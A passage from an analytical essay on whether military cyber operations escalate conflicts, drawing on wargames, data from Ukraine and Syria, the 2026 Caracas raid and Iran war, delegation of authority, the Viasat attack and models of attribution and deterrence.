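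The use of amateur players, a common objection to all such work, may matter less than people think. According to Schneider, cyber experts and nuclear experts played the crises very similarly, differing mostly in the details of how the cyber experts used their tools. In a survey, 800 online workers also showed restraint similar to that of the players in a related crisis game. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), published by The Monkey Cage, reports that 52 percent of the workers chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred an escalatory offensive option. A more serious objection is that neither group expected anyone to die.

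### Cyber attacks and fighting in Ukraine and Syria

Data from real wars are not open to that objection. *Invisible Digital Front*, by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, was the first published statistical study of cyber attacks and physical violence during a war. It appeared in 2019 and covers more than 1,800 cyber attacks and about 26,000 physical military operations by the two sides in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. Kostyuk and Zhukov tested whether a rise in one kind of activity helped predict a rise or fall in the other over the following days.

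Cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and the hackers seemed to have trouble even responding to battlefield events. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result, as the timing of cyber attacks there was independent of the fighting on the ground.

This is the best evidence here on actual combat, and it goes against the fear that every intrusion escalates a war. But the cyber attacks that Kostyuk and Zhukov could count were mostly crude, such as floods of traffic that took websites offline. Few commanders would change their plans, let alone order a bombing, because a website went down. A statistical model of 1,800 incidents is also weak evidence about the effect of a rare, serious attack. The period studied includes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, but one blackout has little effect on an average made up mostly of small disruptions.

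In an integrated force, cyber and kinetic operations should increase together because one commander plans both. If a study found this pattern, the timing alone would not show whether the intrusions made the war more violent or merely accompanied violence that someone had already ordered. The absence of a pattern in Ukraine suggests that the forces there were not well integrated, so the study is least informative about the integrated forces that armies now want.

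Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, which included the Viasat operation in its first hours, was a larger test. The Carnegie Endowment judged that Russian disruptive cyber attacks may have contributed modestly to the initial invasion. A large wave of data-deletion attacks added to the chaos, though the organisations affected reportedly suffered only limited disruption. Within several weeks the attacks had become far fewer and less effective, and after that they did negligible damage to Ukrainian targets. Ukraine was already fighting the invasion with everything it had, so it's hard to see how the data-deletion attacks could have provoked more violence.

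The record outside of war looks similar. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," Valeriano and Jensen wrote in a Cato Institute study that Marks describes. For example, there was no evidence that Moscow launched fewer cyber attacks after American operators disabled the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, on election day in 2018. A review of the research in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* also found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, whether the studies used surveys, simulations or records of real incidents.

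### The raid on Caracas

The American raid of 3 January 2026 closely resembled the radar case. Aircraft had to reach a defended city at night, the power went out, and American forces left with President Nicolás Maduro. American officials have said on the record that cyber forces took part. According to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" to "create a pathway" for the force. A Cyber Command spokesperson told Axios that the command was "proud to support" the operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). Neither said that a cyber operation had cut the power.

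President Trump came closer when he attributed the darkness to "a certain expertise that we have". He did not say what the expertise was, and CyberScoop reports that he later suggested a "discombobulator" had turned out the lights.

The detailed claims come from unnamed officials. *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026) cited these officials as saying that a cyber attack had darkened the capital and that the attackers had also been able to let the power come back on. *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (Goodin, 2026) repeats from the same reporting that most residents lost power for only a few minutes, that some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was captured had none for three days, and that the operation also targeted military radar. Some headlines made the claims sound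 more certain than they were. HSToday's *U.S. Officials Confirm Cyber Role in Caracas Blackout During Maduro Raid* relies on the same unnamed sources.

There is solid evidence of physical damage. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in war, recorded a statement from Venezuela's state electricity company that the attack had "severely damaged" two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, and put several lines out of service. Brumfield (2026), in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, found videos, photographs and accounts of significant damage at three or more substations.

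The two accounts could both be true. An intrusion that somebody reversed after a few minutes could explain the short outage in most of the city, and wrecked equipment could explain the three-day outage near the base. But a damaged substation can also cause a brief failure over a wide area before operators reroute the power, so even the short outage does not establish an intrusion. Investigators would need the control system's logs to determine the cause, and nobody has published them.

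No one has publicly identified a reaction to the cyber operation separate from the reaction to the raid as a whole. The electricity company described the loss of the substations as part of a "planned maneuver that resulted in the kidnapping of the president", according to Axios. Venezuelans saw the blackout as one part of the raid, and the seizure of the president by foreign troops was a larger grievance for the government. The case therefore provides very little evidence about whether a cyber attack alone would have provoked violence. Venezuela's military also lacked sophisticated defences against cyber attacks, as Barnes and Kurmanaev note, and it had little prospect of striking back at the United States by any means.

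The raid does show that cyber operations could also affect violence by changing whether an attack happens and how much force it uses, which the surveys and games hardly address. Caine's "pathway" was a route in for the helicopters. If the president would have called off the raid without it, the cyber operation made the conflict more violent by making an attack possible, whatever Venezuela did in return. If he would have gone ahead and bombed more air defences instead, the cyber operation reduced the violence. The task force on the coast faces the same uncertainty, since opening the breaker might replace the missile or might only make a doubtful flight seem safe enough to order.

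Even the military benefit is hard to measure. According to an analysis published by Airwars, electronic warfare "and possibly cyber" heavily degraded Venezuelan command and control, but air-defence units also stood undisguised in the open, where they were easy targets. Venezuela's forces might have lost that night even if Cyber Command had not taken part.

### The war on Iran

Responses to cyber operations are even harder to identify in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran faced an air campaign from the first day, so its leaders would have had good reason to fire missiles at their attackers whether or not anyone had entered an Iranian network. An Iranian cyber attack on an American company could have been a response to the bombing, a response to an intrusion, or an operation planned months earlier.

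Showing that Iran reacted to the cyber operations alone would require evidence that ties a particular Iranian action to a particular intrusion. The best evidence would be an order that mentions the intrusion, though the Revolutionary Guards are so decentralised that there may be no single order to find. A change in Iran's targets might also help. If Iran had not attacked foreign electricity companies while its barracks were being struck, and did so only after an intrusion shut down its own grid, that would suggest it was responding to the intrusion.

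An earlier episode between the United States and Iran is slightly clearer. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone and attacked ships in the Persian Gulf region, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes or cruise missiles. Jensen and Valeriano treat this as a real example of an offramp. According to Marks, the operation targeted a computer system that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. By October, the Trump administration was reportedly considering another digital strike to punish Iran for a drone attack on Saudi oil facilities.

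So the cyber operation did not start a war, but it did not resolve the United States' problems with Iran either. It may have prevented airstrikes, but nobody can know what the president would have ordered without a cyber option. The same doubt applies to another case that Jensen and Valeriano cite. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with denial-of-service attacks and economic threats rather than military force. But Turkey belongs to NATO, which gave Russia a strong reason to avoid force even without a cyber option.

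### What would settle it

Most of the evidence so far comes from peacetime or from operations too weak to warrant a violent response. In 2022, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* still had no crisis between two nuclear-armed states of similar strength to draw on. It advised policymakers to temper or drop the hope that cyber operations would provide a way to de-escalate a crisis. The evidence gives as little reason to be confident that they would start a war.

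Secrecy also distorts the record. Governments rarely publish their failed operations. Successful ones are more likely to become public, particularly after a victory, when the other side is least able to retaliate. The most informative case might be an intrusion that an opponent discovered during a crisis and nearly answered with force, but both sides would have good reasons to hide it.

More cases alone won't solve the problem. Suppose opponents respond with greater violence to 20 percent of purely conventional raids and to 30 percent of raids that include a cyber attack. A researcher would need about 290 raids of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. No plausible number of wars will produce that many, so the decisive evidence has to come from inside a few governments.

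The most useful case to observe would be a cyber operation that seriously damages a state able to retaliate, while that state is in a military crisis but not yet under physical attack. Its leaders would have to know who was responsible. If records of their meetings showed that they rejected a strike one day and ordered one the next because of the cyber attack, the optimists would have to give up their general claim. If leaders in several such crises responded to the damage as they would to jamming, the fear of escalation would look exaggerated, at least for targets with no link to nuclear forces.

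Researchers could get a weaker answer much sooner by changing the experiments to give officers or officials versions of the coastal crisis that differ in how the radar is disabled: by a missile, jamming, a power cut, or a power cut combined with a missile strike on a nearby base. In half of the versions, the early-warning site would also lose power. Comparing the missile strike alone with the same strike plus the power cut would isolate what the cyber operation adds. Comparing the versions in which the early-warning site keeps or loses power would show whether the effect on early warning matters more than the means of attack.

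## Does delegated authority weaken control over escalation?

Most experiments on cyber escalation vary the weapon and leave the decision with the same few players. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider et al., 2023) also examined whether players delegated it. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region.

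### A wargame about nuclear command networks

In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in the region and declared that it now ruled there. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, one learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them, one had both the weapon and the weakness, and one had neither. The briefings on the weapon and the weakness used almost the same words to explain that the attack would probably work, but that nobody knew how long its effect or the access would last.

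Teams with the weakness did not strike early, although many scholars had expected them to do so before they lost the ability to strike. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nuclear weapons were used by 21 percent of teams with only the weapon, 11 percent of teams with both the weapon and the weakness, and no teams without the weapon. The groups averaged fewer than thirty teams, so 21 percent is about half a dozen teams and the gap between 21 and 11 percent means little. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own missiles would work.

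Players trusted the weapon far more than its cautious description justified. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92 percent of those that also had the weakness. Just over 30 percent of the teams without the weapon wrote an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command network into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and four left it out. Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in the cyber weapon encouraged riskier attacks of other kinds.

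A task force commander could make the same mistake by ordering a flight he would have cancelled had he been less sure of the breaker. But the overconfident players were acting as heads of state and ministers, so the result doesn't show that moving the decision to the capital would prevent overconfidence.

The game provides weaker evidence on delegation. Schneider and colleagues report that many teams responded to the weakness by passing nuclear release authority to lower commanders or by automating the launch. They quote several such plans but do not count them, so the size of the effect is unknown. No opponent responded to the plans. The game therefore shows that people delegate under this kind of pressure, but not how commanders use the authority they receive.

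In one of the plans, the team told lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the nuclear command network. Suppose the opponent on the coast had adopted this plan before the task force opened the breaker. When the early-warning site went dark, a regional missile commander might decide that this met the conditions for nuclear retaliation. He could act alone, even if nobody in the opponent's capital misread the power cut. The task force could not know that its twenty-minute operation had become so dangerous.

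However, Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entanglement and complexity raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental nuclear use. The 2023 study recommends giving command networks more nodes and more routes between them, which disperses the network but keeps authority central. A president who can still reach his commanders after an attack has less reason to delegate authority to them in advance.

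### What the Cold War record can show

The United States pre-delegated nuclear authority to military commanders for about two decades. According to Feaver and Geers, President Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked the Pentagon to brief the commanders so that they all understood them the same way. He had reason to worry that they might not. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet planes on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. That would have been a first strike based on his own reading of the intelligence, which was not the kind of emergency the president had in mind.

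Even so, no commander ever used a nuclear weapon under these instructions, including during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when NATO's supreme commander already had authority to respond to a Soviet attack on Western Europe. This is some reassurance that senior officers can hold dangerous authority without abusing it.

The absence of a wrongful launch is limited reassurance, though. Nineteen years passed between the 1957 authorisation and a reported 1976 plan to revoke some or all of it. Even if the risk of a wrongful launch had been nearly 15 percent a year, there would have been a one-in-twenty chance that none occurred in that time. The emergencies described in the instructions also never happened, so nobody learned how a commander would judge an ambiguous warning when the president could not be reached.

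The record contains more evidence about how limits on delegated authority erode. Long's *A cyber SIOP?*, named after the American nuclear war plan, describes a geographic limit. From the 1960s, the plans of NATO's supreme commander covered NATO territory and the Warsaw Pact countries outside the Soviet Union, while the American plan covered targets inside the Soviet Union. The boundary began to blur in the early 1980s, when the forces in Europe received longer-range missiles. McGraw and Edwards want similar geographic limits on cyber authority. These would be harder to maintain, because a network can carry an effect across a border without anyone choosing a longer-range weapon.

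Delegation can also put third countries at risk. In 1958 Eisenhower worried that a commander's nuclear air-defence weapons might threaten allied territory. Feaver and Geers also note that authority is hard to take back in a fast-moving crisis, when a commander may already have acted or may not know which order is current.

### American cyber operations since 2018

Long observed in 2017 that nuclear authority had become more centralised over time while offensive cyber operations were beginning to decentralise. President Trump's 2018 memorandum then allowed more delegation to the secretary of defense. The operations that have since become public, such as those against the Internet Research Agency, Iran and Caracas, are not known to have provoked a violent response of their own.

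We can infer little about lower commanders from that, because no public account describes one of them approving one of these operations on his own authority. The government has not published how many operations it approved, how many it refused or how many went wrong. No disaster is publicly known, which is mildly encouraging, but a mistake the opponent never noticed would probably have stayed secret.

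Long also shows how authority might move down without anyone deciding to delegate it. Suter, a US Air Force programme, reportedly beams signals into the antennas of air-defence systems to insert false data or malicious code. A regional commander may be able to use it as he would a jammer if officials class it as electronic warfare, but he probably needs approval from the capital if they class it as a cyber operation. Long warns that political leaders could be unpleasantly surprised to find such a system in use without that approval. The task force's jammer might therefore enter the radar's computers under an authority that the president thought covered only jamming with radio noise.

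The location of the cyber teams also matters. Under the Air Force's 2014 plans, only two of the 19 teams that could carry out attacks would be based outside the continental United States, both in Hawaii. A commander in Europe might depend on a team in Texas that he could reach only through undersea cables or satellites. If an enemy cut those links, the commander would still have authority over the team but could not give it orders, while Washington could. McGraw's argument for delegation, that a region may be cut off from higher command, holds only if the commander can still reach the team. The newer doctrine of deploying cyber forces forward would help.

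### Iran's isolated units

The most recent example is Iran, though it involves missiles and drones. The American and Israeli attack of February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which immediately tested the Revolutionary Guards' decentralised system, often called "mosaic defence".

Within days there were explosions in Dubai, Doha, Manama and the Omani port of Duqm, although Oman was acting as a mediator. Mishra's *‘Not our choice’* quotes Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi, who told Al Jazeera when asked about Duqm that Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. So an Iranian minister did blame pre-delegation, specifically for the strike on Oman. He did not say which units he meant, but the headline of NDTV's *Oman Not Our Choice* applied the remark to the Guards.

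His explanation may not be true. According to NDTV, the Associated Press thought it could be an excuse to ease tension with Iran's neighbours. Araghchi also said that the leadership had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were isolated. The message may have reached only some units.

If he was telling the truth, the units may have obeyed instructions that were too general to keep a mediator's port off the target list. Better discipline would not have prevented that. Whoever drafted the instructions would have had to think of Oman beforehand, just as officials in the capital in the radar case would have to think of the early-warning site.

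There is little sign that the explanation helped Iran. Araghchi described some of Iran's neighbours as "not happy" and others as "even angry", and complained that they should pressure the other side instead of Iran. They apparently still held Tehran responsible for what its units did. The New Indian Express' *Iran conflict* reports some practical responses to the attacks: Saudi Arabia said it had intercepted two drones aimed at its Ras Tanura refinery, and QatarEnergy halted liquefied natural gas production. No Gulf government seems to have said publicly whether it believed Araghchi.

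Doubts about who was in charge in Iran continued after the initial shock. Infostart's *Irán* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that Tehran and Washington signed a ceasefire framework on 17 June and that Araghchi later accused Washington of breaking it and resuming the fighting. In July, Hilotin's *Chaos in Iran’s chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (2026) pointed to diplomatic and military actions that seemed to conflict. A ceasefire is difficult for units acting on old instructions because they have to learn that those instructions no longer apply.

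Iran's leaders seem to have responded by tightening command while loosening the limits on targets. *Iran’s new military command and strategic shift toward offensive deterrence* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, presented new military appointments in August as a move towards unified command. But in November an adviser to the Guards' commander said that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had freed the forces to respond anywhere in the world, according to Minval Politika's *Моджтаба Хаменеи «развязал руки» иранской армии*. Press TV's *Iran to pursue ‘offensive’ military doctrine, geographically unrestricted response to aggression* (2026) reported a similar statement by the regular army's spokesman. These statements may be partly a threat, just as one of the wargame teams planned to tell its neighbour about its delegation to deter an attack on its command network.

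As intended, Iran's system let its forces keep fighting after the supreme leader's death. But if Araghchi was right, it also led to a strike on a country that Iran needed as a mediator.

### A calculation with assumed figures

None of these cases shows how many useful operations a force gains for each mistake that delegation adds. The following calculation uses only assumed figures, but it can show what the answer depends on.

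Suppose that a chance to attack a target through its network stays open for four hours on average. Chances close at a steady rate, so one that has lasted three hours is no more likely to end in the next minute than a new one. The share still open when approval arrives is then:

share still open = e^(−delay ÷ average time open)

Approval takes six hours in the capital and half an hour at a lower headquarters. The capital is wrong in 1 percent of the operations it releases and the lower headquarters in 3 percent. A release is wrong if a better-informed reviewer would have refused it, for example because the substation also feeds an early-warning site. Both approve every operation for which the opportunity is still open.

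| Who approves | Delay | Share of releases that are wrong | Usable chances out of 100 | Wrong releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 hours | 1% | 22 | 0.2 |
| Lower headquarters | 30 minutes | 3% | 88 | 2.6 |
| Lower headquarters, as careful as the capital | 30 minutes | 1% | 88 | 0.9 |
| AI system | 1 minute | 3% | Nearly 100 | 3.0 |
| Less accurate AI system | 1 minute | 5% | Nearly 100 | 5.0 |

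Delegation to the lower headquarters produces about twelve times as many wrong releases. The lower headquarters releases four times as many operations, and its staff are less careful, so each release is three times as likely to be wrong. Training them to the capital's standard would still leave four times as many wrong releases as the capital would make, because more operations would go ahead.

In return, the force gains about 26 correct operations for every additional wrong one. That is a good trade if a mistake means that a village loses its street lights for twenty minutes, but a terrible one if it makes a nuclear-armed state think that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun. Both mistakes count equally in an average error rate, which is a reason to delegate by type of target, as those who favor sorting operations by effect suggest.

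Moving the decision from the capital to the lower headquarters added 66 usable chances, for a total of 88. An AI system that approves in one minute adds only about 11 more. If it makes mistakes as often as the lower staff, the extra speed adds few mistakes. But if it is wrong in 5 percent of releases instead of 3, the force gains only about four correct operations for each additional mistake. A small loss of accuracy therefore cancels most of the benefit of saving the last 29 minutes.

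These results depend heavily on how long chances last:

| Average time a chance stays open | Usable after 6 hours | Usable after 30 minutes | Usable after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 5 | 90 |
| 1 hour | Fewer than 1 | 61 | 98 |
| 4 hours | 22 | 88 | Nearly 100 |
| 1 week | 96 | Nearly 100 | Nearly 100 |

If access to the substation lasts for weeks, the capital can take its six hours to decide and lose almost nothing. If a chance to act lasts only ten minutes, as it might when an intruder is active in a force's own network, even the lower headquarters is too slow and only automation helps much. Whether to delegate authority to human commanders matters most when the chance lasts between an hour and a day.

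The formula fits some operations badly. The helicopter flight has a fixed deadline, so delay does no harm if the request reaches the capital by eight in the evening, but a request that arrives at midnight is useless. If the radar crew switches power lines twenty minutes before take-off, half an hour is also too long. The calculation also counts the capital's 78 lost chances as harmless. Carvelli's hurried commander would fire a missile in some of those cases, and if he did so in only ten, central control would have caused ten extra missile strikes.

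Real data could replace most of the assumptions. A cyber command's records should show when a request arrived, when someone approved it and when the team lost access to the target. Independent reviewers could estimate the error rates by re-examining past decisions, including refusals, which may have blocked sound operations. They would need about 770 releases at each level to reliably distinguish a 1 percent error rate from a 3 percent one, but brigades have none to examine.

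Exercises could supply the missing cases. An army could give a brigade staff and a national staff the same few hundred target folders, some with a hidden link to a hospital or an early-warning site. It could then measure how long each staff took and how many of the folders with hidden links each approved.

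## Can a state tell who attacked it and on whose order?

When Iran's foreign minister blamed isolated units for the strike on Oman, he denied that the leadership had chosen the target but not that Iranian forces had carried out the strike. Nobody outside Iran could check his claim. After a cyber attack, a government may have to work out both who carried it out and who ordered it, and evidence of one often doesn't help establish the other.

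### From traces to a culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical analysts find out how the intruders got in and what they did. Operational analysts combine this with other intelligence to work out what kind of attacker was capable of it. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. An investigation can start at any level, for example with a tip from a spy. Uncertainty tends to grow at the higher levels, because log files can show how someone entered a network but rarely show the motive.

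Technical evidence includes servers that an attacker has used before, code that appeared in earlier attacks, and mistakes such as a forgotten email address. Working hours can also help identify an attacker. When the United States indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, it noted that their servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Attackers can easily fake their hours or the language in their code, so these clues are more useful as supporting evidence than as the main basis for a case.

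The difficulty of an attack also narrows the list of suspects. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had to be tested on the same model of centrifuge, which few states could obtain. In the radar case, investigators would ask who had studied the electricity company's control system and who gained from twenty minutes without radar.

Governments have an advantage over private investigators because they can also use secret intelligence. In 1998 American officials discovered the Moonlight Maze intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and other organisations, and FBI investigators were overwhelmed at first. Military intelligence staff then added intercepts, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which could show whether someone had recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this additional intelligence let them attribute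 the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

A missile's flight path usually points to the force that fired it, but investigators of a cyberattack may have to identify a person before they can identify the organisation. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, then used details in Chen's online photos to locate the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

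This kind of work takes time, and political leaders may have to decide before it is finished. Rid and Buchanan also note that a minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. The opponent's leaders in the radar case would have to choose among these explanations while helicopters crossed their coast.

### Going public

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) treats accusing an attacker in public as a separate decision from identifying it. A government that knows the culprit may keep quiet or complain in private. It may also go public to set norms, deter further attacks, warn other potential victims, rally allies or make the attacker rebuild its tools. The paper cites a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups, which found that exposure interrupted the groups' work but did not deter them.

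The decision also depends on what the accusation would reveal, how serious the attack was, relations with the accused state and what the government can do next. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four men from the GRU, Russian military intelligence, in a car full of hacking equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Dutch also had a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport in Moscow. They could publish this evidence without losing a source, but they waited nearly six months, partly to gather allies.

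The taxi receipt is very good evidence of who employed the men, but it doesn't show the rank of whoever sent them. An intercepted order might. However, the government could lose its source by publishing the intercept, so the best evidence of who gave an order is often the hardest to use in public.

Sometimes the attacker settles the question by claiming the attack. War on the Rocks' *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2016) distinguishes secrecy during an operation, which is often technically necessary, from the political choice of whether to claim credit afterwards. An integrated force may have little reason to stay silent about its cyberattacks once its troops have crossed the border, although Russia did not claim the attack on Viasat.

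### The Viasat attack

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), modems inside Ukraine began to flood one part of the KA-SAT satellite network with malicious traffic at 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, making it hard for other modems to stay online. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes.

The attackers had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device. They moved through the network to the part used to manage the modems, then sent legitimate management commands that overwrote essential data in the memory of a large number of modems at once. The satellite was unharmed and a factory reset could restore a modem, but by 30 March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get customers back online.

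The attack cut off most of the active modems on that part of the network in Ukraine, where it served several thousand customers. It also affected tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe, so most of the victims were outside the country Russia was invading. In Germany, operators lost remote control of 5,800 wind turbines. The task force would have to fear the same kind of spread at the substation, though the effects of this attack crossed several borders.

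How much the hack hurt the Ukrainian army is less clear. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported an immediate and significant loss of military communications. In March, Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, had also spoken of a huge loss. But that September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had used the satellite link mainly as a backup to land lines.

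Suspicion fell on Russia immediately, but the public case took longer to build. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists a Washington Post report of 28 March in which American officials blamed the Russian military. Three days later, the security company SentinelOne described AcidRain, the malware that had disabled the modems. According to Digital Watch's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack*, SentinelOne had medium confidence that AcidRain was similar to VPNFilter, malware that the FBI had attributed to Russia in 2018.

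The formal accusation came on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. The European Union spoke for its 27 members, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia issued similar statements, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* (2022). ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government* attributes the delay to the higher confidence governments need before they go public. Coordination probably also took time, since Egloff and Smeets note that joint statements require a lot of diplomatic preparation.

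Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, stressed that the EU was blaming the Russian government for the first time, according to Atalayar's *EU accuses Russia of launching cyber-attack an hour before invading Ukraine*. Earlier statements had referred only to attacks from Russian territory. The Scottish newspaper The Herald reports that Britain's cyber security agency blamed Russian military intelligence (the GRU) for the smaller attacks on Ukrainian government websites in January, but only "Russia" for the attack on Viasat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) names the GRU for the Viasat attack. None of these accounts identifies the person who approved it.

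### What a missile strike reveals about a power cut

Suppose a city loses power one night. Knowing only this, its government puts the probability that the neighbouring state caused the outage at 0.3. The alternatives are a fault, criminals or some other state. A few minutes later, the neighbour's missiles hit the city.

If the neighbour cut the power, the probability of missiles arriving within minutes is 0.5, because it may well have planned the two together. If it didn't, the missiles are a coincidence with a probability of 0.01. The government can now update its estimate with Bayes' rule:

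(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.15 ÷ 0.157 ≈ 0.96

The missiles have turned a suspicion into near certainty, without any forensic work. They came after the power cut, so they can't have caused it, whereas the bombs in Caracas may have caused the power cut there.

The estimate depends heavily on the 0.01. In a long war with missile attacks most nights, an ordinary fault could easily occur just before one. If the probability of such a coincidence is 0.25, the estimate rises only to 0.46. A third state could also time its own attack so that the neighbour is blamed. Rid and Buchanan warn that formal methods can give attribution a false precision, and no one should conclude from the decimals here that a real government could know its starting figure to within 0.1.

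To ask who gave the order, the government needs another starting figure. Suppose it thinks that, if the neighbour did it, there is a 0.75 chance that the capital approved the attack and a 0.25 chance that a local commander decided alone. A commander who controls both the missiles and the cyber team can time them as well as the capital can, so the probability of missiles is 0.5 in either case:

(0.75 × 0.5) ÷ (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

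The estimate doesn't move at all. It depends entirely on what the government already believed about the neighbour's chain of command:

| Starting belief that the capital approved, if the neighbour did it | Capital approved | Local commander decided | Neighbour did not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| 75% | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 50% | 48% | 48% | 4% |

At present a victim can often start near the top row, because most states seem to reserve approval for senior leaders. If states delegate that authority during a large war, as Bobenrieth and Watts expect, victims will move towards the bottom row, where they are sure which state attacked them but have no idea whether its leaders intended the attack.

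The calculation assumes that the local commander could have fired the missiles himself. If only the capital could release them, he could have matched the power cut to them only by luck or with advance notice. If that lowers the probability of such a match under his own order to 0.05, a government that started with an even split should be 91 percent sure that the capital approved the power cut, provided the neighbour did it. Integration makes it hard to tell who gave the order mainly when one local commander controls both weapons, an arrangement that supporters of delegation want.

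Whether a commander acted alone or on orders may not matter much in law, because a state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their orders. It matters more for deciding how to respond. If the commander acted alone, a message to his capital might be enough to stop him, and bombing the capital could start a war that its leaders had not chosen. If the leaders ordered the attack, waiting for them to restrain the commander gives them time to prepare another.

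### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models how uncertainty about who attacked affects deterrence. A defender faces several possible attackers, each of which privately knows how much it would gain from attacking. If one of them attacks, the defender receives a signal that may point to the right state, point to the wrong one or miss the attack. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone, and wants to punish only the guilty.

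An attacker weighs its gain against the extra risk of punishment that the attack brings:

extra risk = chance of punishment if it attacks − chance of punishment if it does not

Imperfect attribution can reduce the difference between the consequences of attacking and those of holding back. A guilty state may escape blame, and an innocent one may be blamed anyway, which gives it less reason to hold back.

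The attackers also affect one another. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect it more after any ambiguous attack and suspect the others less. The others are then less likely to be blamed, so they become more aggressive too.

In the model, some improvements in attribution help the defender, but others can weaken deterrence. The defender gains if it detects more attacks and can identify the culprits just as well as before, if it has fewer false alarms, or if it fails to detect an attack that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong state.

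A simple example with invented figures shows how better detection can weaken deterrence. The defender has two hostile neighbours, North and East, and retaliates only when it is at least 70 percent sure who attacked. Its sensors detect North's attacks, but East's look like equipment faults. Every alarm therefore points to North, and North mostly holds back. The defender then buys sensors that also detect East's attacks but can't tell them from North's. If the two are equally likely to attack, each alarm now leaves the defender only 50 percent sure who is responsible. It therefore doesn't retaliate, so East is still undeterred and North no longer has much to fear either.

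Looking for more certainty can also backfire. Suppose alarms that point to North are right 75 percent of the time, so the defender always retaliates. A new forensic test sorts these alarms into two equal groups, one right 95 percent of the time and the other 55 percent, and the defender now retaliates only after the first kind. It hits an innocent North far less often, but a guilty North escapes retaliation more than a third of the time.

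A defender can strengthen deterrence if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, because after an attack it may prefer not to retaliate when it is unsure who was responsible. But Baliga and his co-authors find that the defender should not always promise to retaliate more after every kind of signal. The earlier calculation suggests that the problem is smaller for a defender facing an integrated force, because missiles can make clear which state attacked. The model probably fits the months before a war better than the war itself.

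The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. If a victim wanted to punish only the person who gave the order, it would have two suspects within one state, the government and the local commander. By the model's logic, a commander with a reputation for acting alone would then help his government avoid blame, and the government might take more risks. A victim can remove that protection by holding the state responsible whoever gave the order, as the Gulf states apparently did with Iran, but it will then sometimes punish leaders for an attack they would have stopped.

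### Hacktivist fronts

States at war can also attack through a group of supposed volunteers. The US Army War College's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Guide* (2016) considers cyber attacks easy to deny, especially when individual hackers conduct them. Once a war starts, genuine hacktivists, who hack for a political cause, attack the enemy's websites on their own, and a state's front group can hide among them.

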